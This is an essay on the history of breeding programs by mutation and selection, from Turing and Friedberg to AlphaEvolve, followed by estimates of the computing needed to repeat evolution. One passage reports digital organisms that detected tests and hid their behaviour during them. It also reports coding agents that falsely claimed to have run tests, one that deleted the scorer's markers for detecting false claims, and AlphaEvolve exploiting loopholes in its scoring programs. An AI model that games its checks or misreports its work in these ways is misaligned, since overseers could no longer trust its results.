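Some of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without supposing that the machine had feelings. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

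Rewards and punishments carry very little information, however. Turing imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, who would end up very sore. English carries very roughly five bits a word, so even a 250-word poem would take more than a thousand yes-or-no answers. He therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give instructions in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. The machine could learn to obey this language through rewards and punishments, and would then need far fewer of them.

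Turing left open how much to build into the child machine at the start. It could be made as simple as possible, or it could be given a complete system of logic. With such a system, it could combine "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" with "Everything that teacher says is true" and then begin its homework.

Turing also recommended a random element. He illustrated this with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until one fits. Working upwards is better here, since it reaches the only answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, while random picking takes 149 tries on average. But a systematic search may have to cross an enormous stretch with no solutions before it finds the first one. Turing thought a great many different forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher, which makes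 random picking more attractive, and he pointed out that evolution also works this way.

### Combining the two proposals

In Turing's proposal, an experimenter teaches child machines and selects among them by how well they learn, not by how well they play the imitation game. The interrogator comes in only when an educated machine is ready to play. Turing did see education as preparation for the game. One benefit he mentioned was that a taught machine should not need special coaching to seem fallible, since learnt processes never give completely certain results.

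Turing came closest to connecting the imitation game and the child machine when he described learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". If that criterion is an interrogator's verdict, and the search compares many machines instead of training one, the result is selection for human-seeming behaviour.

This change removes most of what Turing was relying on to speed up the search. An interrogator sees five minutes of text, answers only "human" or "machine", and does not know which part of the program to alter. Almost every early candidate would also fail. A teacher can notice that one babbling machine picks up words faster than another, but an interrogator would immediately recognise both as machines. The search would then have no more guidance than the eight-bit search in which only a perfect string scored a point.

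Interrogators are easier to find than judges of child machines, because anyone who can hold a conversation can act as an interrogator, whereas comparing child machines takes an expert. The first attempts to breed programs used automatic scoring instead of either kind of judge. Richard Friedberg's experiments at IBM, published in 1958, scored programs on very simple tasks.

### Block's table of replies

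Breeding machines for good conversation makes sense only if conversing well is a sign of intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle converse by looking up every reply in a "dictionary". The philosopher Ned Block developed this objection in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

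Block first set aside the human judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced against machines. He considered a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever, and described a machine that would meet it for an hour:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A large team of programmers records every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
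3. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
4. After each further remark, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, and again copies out the next sentence from one of them.

The machine would have an answer for everything, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a good pun, a programmer must have thought of it for that exact point in the conversation. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it.

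Block thought that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, not just that of its programmers. Turing's child machine might therefore be intelligent after a good education, but an interrogator who saw only its replies could not tell it from Block's lookup table.

One objection to Block's table is that nobody could build it. Block supposed that there were about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's test would use a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Copeland answers that Turing never offered a definition, and needed only the claim that whatever plays the game well in the actual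 world thinks. Shieber also grants that the table is conceivable, but argues that passing the test is still excellent evidence of intelligence under very weak assumptions about what physics allows.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long such a machine could last. People speak about 200 words a minute, which at five bits a word comes to 16.7 bits a second, and every extra bit doubles the number of conversations to store. He imagined filling the universe with memory at one bit per Planck volume, a space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. That would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, so the longest conversation it could cover is

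$$\frac{\log_2(5 \times 10^{183})}{16.7} \approx 37 \text{ seconds}$$

A universe ten times as wide would raise the limit by only 0.6 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds. Typing is slower than speech, but at 40 words a minute that store would still run out after about 28 seconds, far short of Turing's five minutes.

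The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questioned whether the table would be as stupid as a toaster. Suppose researchers had a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could, in principle, turn it into a table that gave the same replies by computing them in advance. No programmer would have thought up any of the puns. If the original model was intelligent, it is hard to say when the conversion removed that intelligence. This is a good reason not to dismiss every such table, but it doesn't apply to the one that Block's programmers wrote by hand.

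The argument from size rules out only a machine that has a stored answer for everything. Block pointed out that people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks for everything else. Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude such a machine, because the machine needs good replies only to what interrogators are likely to ask. A search scored by interrogators' verdicts would probably find such a machine before one that could learn, since random changes are much more likely to produce a few good tricks than a general ability to learn.

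## Programs bred inside computers, from 1958 to the present

In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, a medical student, tried to make a computer write its own programs at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) reported his reasoning that if machines were ever to translate languages or practise a profession, either people would have to reduce those activities to an exact science, or the machines would have to work without exact instructions. He wanted to find out whether the second was possible.

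### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg simulated a very simple computer called Herman, which ran programs of 64 instructions. A "Teacher" program set Herman a task, such as reading two bits and reporting whether both were 1, and checked the answer. A "Learner" program kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 positions. It switched between them and occasionally replaced one with a random instruction. Whenever Herman succeeded, the Learner credited the instructions then in use, making them more likely to appear in later attempts.

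Herman learned a few extremely simple tasks, but on one of the simplest it failed several hundred thousand times before its first success. According to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), learning took about a thousand times longer than it would have taken to test random programs until one worked.

Minsky, a mathematician at MIT and one of the founders of AI, attributed the Learner's poor results partly to what he called the mesa phenomenon. In a fitness landscape, every possible program is a point on a map, neighbouring programs differ by one instruction, and the height of the ground is the score. An evolutionary search tries to climb this landscape in small steps. But changing one instruction usually either makes no difference or breaks the program, so the landscape consists of flat areas (mesas) with cliffs between them. On flat ground, the Learner in effect kept retesting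 the same failed program, while a random program would at least have been a new attempt.

Herman's design also made it hard to credit the right instructions when a program worked. Five instructions might do the job together while the other 59 did nothing. Friedberg's Learner rewarded instructions individually, although an instruction that helps one program can ruin another. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. He asked whether, if winning a game of chess takes a million decisions, each should get a millionth of the credit.

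The second report titled *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959) compared improved machines with and without the scoring of instructions, and concluded that scoring could help. Minsky disagreed, and thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random. The improved system was still slightly slower than chance, even after the experimenters gave it some useful instructions to start with. He was more impressed when they split a problem into parts and solved these one after another, which worked without any rewards for instructions. Splitting helps because a program that must solve every part at once has a much smaller chance of success. If a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing each of two unrelated tasks, it has one chance in 90 billion of doing both, whereas solving them separately would take about 600,000 attempts.

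### Machines that predict the next symbol

In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965), Fogel, Owens and Walsh proposed evolving finite-state machines as a route to artificial intelligence. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its output and next state. They regarded intelligence as the ability to predict one's surroundings and choose a suitable response, so they scored the machines on predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Language models train on a much larger version of the same task.

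For example, a machine with two states, A and B, might have to predict the repeating sequence 110110. In state A, it always predicts 1 and stays in A. In state B, it predicts 0 after reading a 1 and then returns to A. The machine starts in A, so it never reaches B. A mutation then changes one link, so that reading a 1 in state A sends the machine to B.

| | | | | | | | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
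| Symbol read | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Next symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Parent predicts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Offspring predicts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

The fitness landscape is easier to search here than it was for Herman, because a machine can gain an unused state without losing any points, and a later mutation can then connect it.

*Evolutionary Programming*, a set of course slides on the trio's 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, describes the experiments. The program started with three identical five-state machines. Each produced one mutated offspring, and the program kept the best three of the six. One of the first four experiments produced perfect predictors of the repeating sequence 101110011101 after 19 symbols. Machines could grow until they stored the whole sequence, so in later runs the experimenters penalised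 machines 1% for each state.

They then tried a sequence with a 1 at the position of every prime number. The machines soon scored well with very few states, because primes become rarer as numbers get larger and a machine that always predicts 0 is usually right. The experimenters changed the score so that a correctly predicted 1 earned as many points as there were 0s before it. The machines then learned to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as non-prime, and showed some sign of doing the same with multiples of 5.

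The researchers thought they had begun to mechanise the scientific method, since scientists also produce a succession of models and keep the ones that predict best. They even suggested that machines whose goal was self-preservation might begin to show self-awareness. But in another test, machines evolved on 16 different signals failed to group the signals into the four families that people could see at a glance. Longer runs would have been far from enough to get from divisibility by three to self-awareness, because nobody had a way to score the steps in between.

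### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray bred programs without scoring them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that selection by fixed rules could never be as creative as natural selection. In his system, Tierra, programs copied themselves inside a block of computer memory, usually 60,000 instructions long, and competed for space and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand, using 80 instructions, and it did nothing except reproduce. Random errors introduced variation, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted old or faulty programs.

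Ray knew that almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so he designed a language for evolution. It had only 32 possible instructions, whereas a comparable language had about 10¹¹, counting the numbers embedded in its instructions. Programs in Tierra also referred to one another by pattern rather than by exact address. A jump instruction searched for the nearest matching pattern, much as one molecule binds to another with a complementary shape.

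Parasites were possible because each program could write only in its own part of the memory but could run its neighbours' instructions. Programs of about 45 instructions appeared that had lost their copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Then came hosts that resisted the parasites, and hyper-parasites that took processor time from the parasites. Ray had not specified any of these strategies. His *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the parasites and hyper-parasites as exploiting other creatures for information or energy.

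Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the major groups of animals appeared. Tierra never produced one, even in a later version that ran on a network of computers. Ray had done away with the score, but selection still favoured programs that copied themselves faster, because they left more descendants. Short programs take less time to copy, and one lineage shrank from 80 instructions to 22 and reproduced nearly six times as fast. Tierra is good evidence that evolution in a computer can produce ways of life its designer did not plan. But selection would have favoured intelligence only if it helped programs copy themselves, and in such a simple world it didn't.

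### Creatures that swam, walked and cheated

Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together in 1994. The creatures were rectangular blocks connected by movable joints, with sensors and a network of simple calculating units to control the muscles. Mutations could change the size of a block, add a limb or rewire the network, and two parents could combine their designs. A typical population had 300 creatures. Each spent about ten seconds in a simulated world, and the best fifth survived to produce the next generation. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a computer with 32 processors.

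Sims scored his simulated creatures for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. Some evolved into snakes that wound through the water, and others paddled with flippers, crawled like inchworms or hopped. The search worked well because many small changes improved the score a little. For example, a slightly larger flipper made a creature slightly faster. Sims thought that methods like this might one day produce intelligent behaviour, perhaps by having creatures compete against each other. He expected their control systems to be a mess that nobody could understand.

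Sims's creatures also scored well in ways he hadn't intended. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he links to a reel of bloopers that includes some examples. A tall creature can reach a high speed on land by falling over, so Sims let each one collapse and settle before the test began. He warned that evolution would exploit any error in the simulated physics that provided free energy.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of stories from researchers whose evolved programs surprised them. In one, experimenters wanted simulated creatures to jump and rewarded them for the height of their centre of gravity, which produced tall towers that stood still. When the experimenters instead rewarded the height of the block that had started nearest the ground, tall creatures toppled over and swung their feet into the air. In another, a program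 that was supposed to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, tried to remove mutations that made them reproduce faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The rate of reproduction levelled off for a while, then rose again because some organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing during the test. Ofria then gave the test the same mix of inputs as the organisms' normal surroundings. This helped, but some organisms began to skip, some of the time, the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so they could still pass the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

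A search keeps whatever scores highest, and there are usually more ways to get a high score than the experimenter thought of. When a creature topples over instead of jumping, anyone watching can see what went wrong and change the scoring. It would be much harder to notice that a program had found a way to pass a test of reasoning without reasoning.

### A billion neurons by 2001

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher at the ATR laboratory near Kyoto, wanted to evolve a whole brain. In *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he promised a billion artificial neurons by 2001. They would control a thousand behaviours of a robot kitten, or perhaps a household cleaning robot.

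The neurons grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules and the state of their neighbours. Evolution acted on a list of instructions, such as "extend", "turn left" and "split", that steered growing trails across the grid. Where trails met, they could form synapses. A program then scored the resulting neural network on a task such as producing a regular wave. De Garis had written 11,000 rules by hand for a two-dimensional version of the grid, and by December 1995 he had more than 140,000 for an unfinished three-dimensional one.

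He calculated that evolving a million neurons would take nearly five months on the machines of the time. If speed and density each improved 16-fold by 2001, evolving a billion neurons would take about 19 months, or two months with more machines. These were minimum times, as he pointed out, and did not include the time people would need to think.

De Garis answered Minsky's problem of flat ground by arguing that if each neuron had hundreds of synapses, cutting one would make little difference, so the fitness landscape should be smooth. He also argued that people wouldn't need to understand such a brain, however complex it was, as long as its scores kept rising, but nobody knew whether they would.

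| Date | Promise or result | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Artificial brain promised for 2001 | 1 billion |
| 1997 | Circuits reported to exist | 10 million |
| Late 1990s | Planned brain for the robot kitten | 40 million |
| 2001 | Capacity of the finished machine | about 75 million |

In 1997, de Garis, in *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, still expected to reach a billion neurons on time. The plan reported in Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* had only 40 million, in up to 32,000 modules. The company Genobyte built the hardware, which the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* listed as the most complex artificial brain. According to *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, the company's founder could show a visitor a virtual robot cat walking on a laptop.

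Even the figure of 75 million neurons mostly reflected how much the machine's memory could hold. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara write in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* that the machine could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second. But people had to specify what each module should do and how the modules should connect. To fill the machine, they would have had to devise tens of thousands of tasks and a way to score each one, then design a brain from the resulting modules, which would still have required knowing how a brain works.

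De Garis moved to Starlab, a research company in Brussels, which bought one of the machines in 2000 and went bankrupt in 2001. The bankruptcy ended the project, according to *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, a mailing-list post that reproduces his account. Still, there is little reason to think that a few more years would have produced the promised brain.

### What an improvement costs

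Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, finds improvements with far less computation than mutation. The simplest way to find out which way to adjust each of a network's n parameters is to measure the network's error on some examples, then change one parameter at a time and measure again after each change. This takes n + 1 measurements. Minsky considered it a great virtue of hill-climbing that this effort grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, but a network with a billion parameters would need about a billion measurements before the first step.

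Gradient descent gets the same information from backpropagation. A program runs the network once, then works backwards through the formula, using calculus to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, so the total is about three runs, whether the network has ten parameters or a billion. Backpropagation also largely solves the credit-assignment problem for neural networks, because it calculates a contribution for every parameter.

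An evolutionary search can save effort by changing all the parameters at random and keeping the result if the error falls. About half of all tiny random changes help, but they help very little, because there are so many directions to move in and nearly all of them are almost sideways. Compared with a gradient step of the same size, the average gain per trial is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

For a billion parameters, this is about one part in 79,000. Mutation would therefore need about 79,000 evaluations to make the progress that gradient descent makes with the computation of three. Even this comparison overstates mutation's progress, because its sideways movement can do harm when the landscape curves.

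Mutation is still useful for evolving programs made of machine instructions, because it requires only a way to score each variant. Backpropagation requires a formula in which small changes have small, calculable effects, and swapping one instruction for another is not a small change of this kind. Evolution can also take less computation than the calculation suggests when the network is already good. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, improved language models with billions of parameters using only 30 random variants in each round, but those models had already gained most of their ability from ordinary training by gradient descent.

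### Language models that propose the changes

Since 2023, researchers have revived evolutionary search by letting a language model suggest the mutations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described in *AlphaEvolve*, works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes another program to score the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a Gemini language model.
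3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program tests the new version, AlphaEvolve adds promising ones to the database, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. It found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

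In 2026, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*. One of these is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either three who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to each other. The paper raised the lower bound on this number from 60 to 61.

Language models help with the problem that defeated Friedberg, a flat search landscape in which most small changes to a program don't affect its score. Minsky wrote that a search on such a landscape needs either large steps or a different definition of which programs are neighbours. A language model provides both, since it can replace one whole sorting method with another, changing dozens of lines at once, and the new program will often still run. AlphaEvolve can succeed with only thousands of suggestions from the model,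 while Friedberg's machine needed several hundred thousand attempts to learn a trivial task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to the program that makes the changes. It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent examined records of its failures, suggested an improvement to itself and wrote the new version. The system kept an archive of working versions, including some with mediocre scores, in case they led to something better.

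After 80 rounds, it solved 50% of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better file-editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Newer language models have since scored far higher than 50% with simple, hand-written agents, so better models have mattered more than this kind of evolution. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor, also lets the system rewrite the procedure that generates its improvements, which was fixed in the original.

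Language models have not solved the problem of cheating. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine noticed that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, and tried to remove this behaviour through evolution. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. For *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it also exploited loopholes in carelessly written scoring programs.

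AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are far from evolving a mind from scratch. They evolve software using a language model whose parameters stay fixed and which has already learned a great deal about programming and mathematics in training. Minsky wrote that a learning system could do without a carefully graded series of problems only if it had advanced resources at the start or could search on the vast scale of organic evolution. Both systems start with advanced resources, so their success is weak evidence that mutation and selection could produce intelligence without such resources.

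## How much computing it would take to repeat evolution

Natural selection had no language model to suggest its mutations, and it still produced people. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, took this as a reason for confidence about AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Considerable intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves.
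2. Evolution and engineering work in much the same way. Both try large numbers of designs, keep the best, and build complicated things out of simpler parts, all with limited time and materials.
3. So if evolution managed to design something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task".
4. Human culture tries out ideas far faster than genes do, so engineers should need much less time than evolution did.

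Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane. He thought computers mainly lacked power. They were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and he expected engineers could close the gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply preserved among old computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory, doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more processing power.

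Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first, which is ordinary biology, is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means. The second, which needs a defence, is that if evolution can do this, people can probably do it too within centuries, barring disasters or a decision not to build such machines. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than half.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two evolutionary arguments that human-level machine intelligence is feasible. Both assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it didn't take extraordinary luck. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead assumes that computers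 will soon be fast enough to repeat all the selection that led to human beings.

The argument from problem difficulty is hard to test because it relies on confidence in engineers that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom remarked that anyone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument. The argument from evolutionary algorithms makes a checkable claim about computing power.

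### Counting the neurons

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. FLOP without the S means the total number of operations, so a machine that runs at 10 FLOPS for a minute performs 600 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom ignored everything that happened before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. In an evolutionary search, the most expensive part is usually testing the candidates, and testing a brain plausibly means running it. They therefore estimated how many neurons were running at any one time:

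1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today.
2. If each had 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is probably too many, because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
3. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. The people alive before farming would have added fewer than 10¹⁸.
4. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must run 10⁹ times faster than life.

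If simulating one neuron at its natural speed takes c FLOPS, the computer needs a speed of

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c \ \text{FLOPS}$$

The value of c depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
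| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end is right, but the lower end should be 10³⁴. At 10³¹ FLOPS, each neuron would get one operation every 17 minutes. The paper doesn't include the calculation, but one gets 10³¹ by applying the thousandfold reduction for the most abstract models to 10³⁴ instead of 10³⁷.

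The fastest computer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOPS would take a century, and reaching the corrected figure of 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

In June 2026, TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers, put a Chinese machine called LineShine first, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. LineShine is about 220 times as fast as the K computer, but it would still need 4.5 × 10¹⁵ years for the least demanding version of the calculation, more than 300,000 times the age of the universe. The largest AI data centres do less precise arithmetic much faster, but even a machine a thousand times as fast as LineShine would take over four trillion years.

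### What engineers could leave out

An engineer would not need to copy evolution exactly. Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, and often worked against it. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten young gains little from being able to learn. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as those that parasites and immune systems evolved in response to each other. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, and could give candidates gradually harder intelligence tests.

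Shulman and Bostrom thought such improvements might plausibly save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they could not say whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. Starting from 10³⁴ FLOPS, saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10²⁹, which is still far out of reach. Saving 10 leaves 10²⁴, or about 450,000 LineShines, and saving 25 leaves 10⁹, which is slower than an ordinary laptop. The computing required by the argument from evolutionary algorithms could therefore be unattainable or easily available, depending on the size of the savings. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that they would be large enough.

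The neuron count also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, but a programmer would have to simulate one. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, and important developments might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom expected a simple artificial world, designed to reward abstract reasoning, to work better than a copy of nature. Some of Sims's simulated creatures evolved to exploit errors in their world's physics, which suggests that somebody would also have to keep fixing such errors.

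### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020) used a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to help forecast when AI would have at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared the computation needed to train such an AI with six biological quantities, or anchors. The lowest was the computation one brain performs between birth and about age 32. The highest, the evolution anchor, was all the computation animal brains had performed since the first neurons.

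She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10⁴ FLOPS. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

$$10^{4} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \ \text{FLOP}$$

Performing this total number of operations in a year would take about 3 × 10³³ FLOPS, which is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The estimates agree because both imply that the world's animals perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, although Cotra calculated this from worms and Shulman and Bostrom from insects.

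Cotra used the evolution anchor mainly as a cautious upper estimate. She gave it a weight of only 10%, but thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. One reason was AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, which all those worms would perform in a hundredth of a second. If learning were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

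According to the blog post *Biological Anchors*, the forecast as a whole gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2052. A follow-up from 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that date much too late, mainly because the forecast underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra had expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. The evolution anchor also turned out to be far higher than necessary. The nearly general models of 2026 probably needed less than a trillionth of 10⁴¹ FLOP, since even a machine a thousand times as fast as LineShine would perform only about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. But these models learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved, so their success doesn't show how much computing it would take to start from worms.

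Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had counted what happened in brains but left out the computation needed to simulate an environment for them. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected estimates of that computation. Sempere's figures, from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would add almost nothing to the total of 10⁴¹, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would raise it to 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up, realising that such an estimate would be based on a guess about what might be enough rather than on what evolution did.

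They also tried to set an upper limit from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. They calculated that if all of it had powered brains like ours, those brains could have performed 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly less than Cotra's total. This limit looks far too low. Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts to Earth, and a human brain uses about 20 watts to perform what Cotra estimated as 10¹⁵ FLOPS. On those figures, a billion years of sunlight could power nearly 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so the energy limit doesn't rule out Cotra's estimate.

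### The planets where nobody evolved

All these totals cover a single planet. If evolution produced intelligence on only one living planet in a million, a computer might have to repeat the process about a million times, raising the total from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a correction of up to this size from the forecaster Ege Erdil.

Shulman and Bostrom described two possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce something like people. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces them. We can't tell which is true just from the fact that we evolved, because everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where something like people evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises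 because observers can only see situations that contain observers.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

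Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and intelligence evolves on 500 of them if it is easy to evolve, or on 5 if it is hard. Every civilisation has the same population, and you initially think the two hypotheses are equally likely. Suppose also that other clever animals evolve independently on 80% of the planets with civilisations if intelligence is easy to evolve, and on 20% if it is hard.

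| What you take into account | Easy, under SSA | Easy, under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Intelligent beings evolved on your planet | 50% | 99% |
| Other clever animals evolved there too | 80% | 99.8% |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), your own evolution is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every civilisation in either universe would observe that it had evolved. The other animals are evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because civilisations see them four times as often if it does. The self-indication assumption (SIA) immediately favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of a hundred, because that hypothesis implies a hundred times as many observers.

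With Shulman and Bostrom's figure, the boost is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so hardly any discovery in biology could outweigh it. They calculated that a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because then it should have appeared sooner on Earth and aliens might already have arrived. But SIA still settles a biological question with very little biological evidence. It also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we must be certain that it does.

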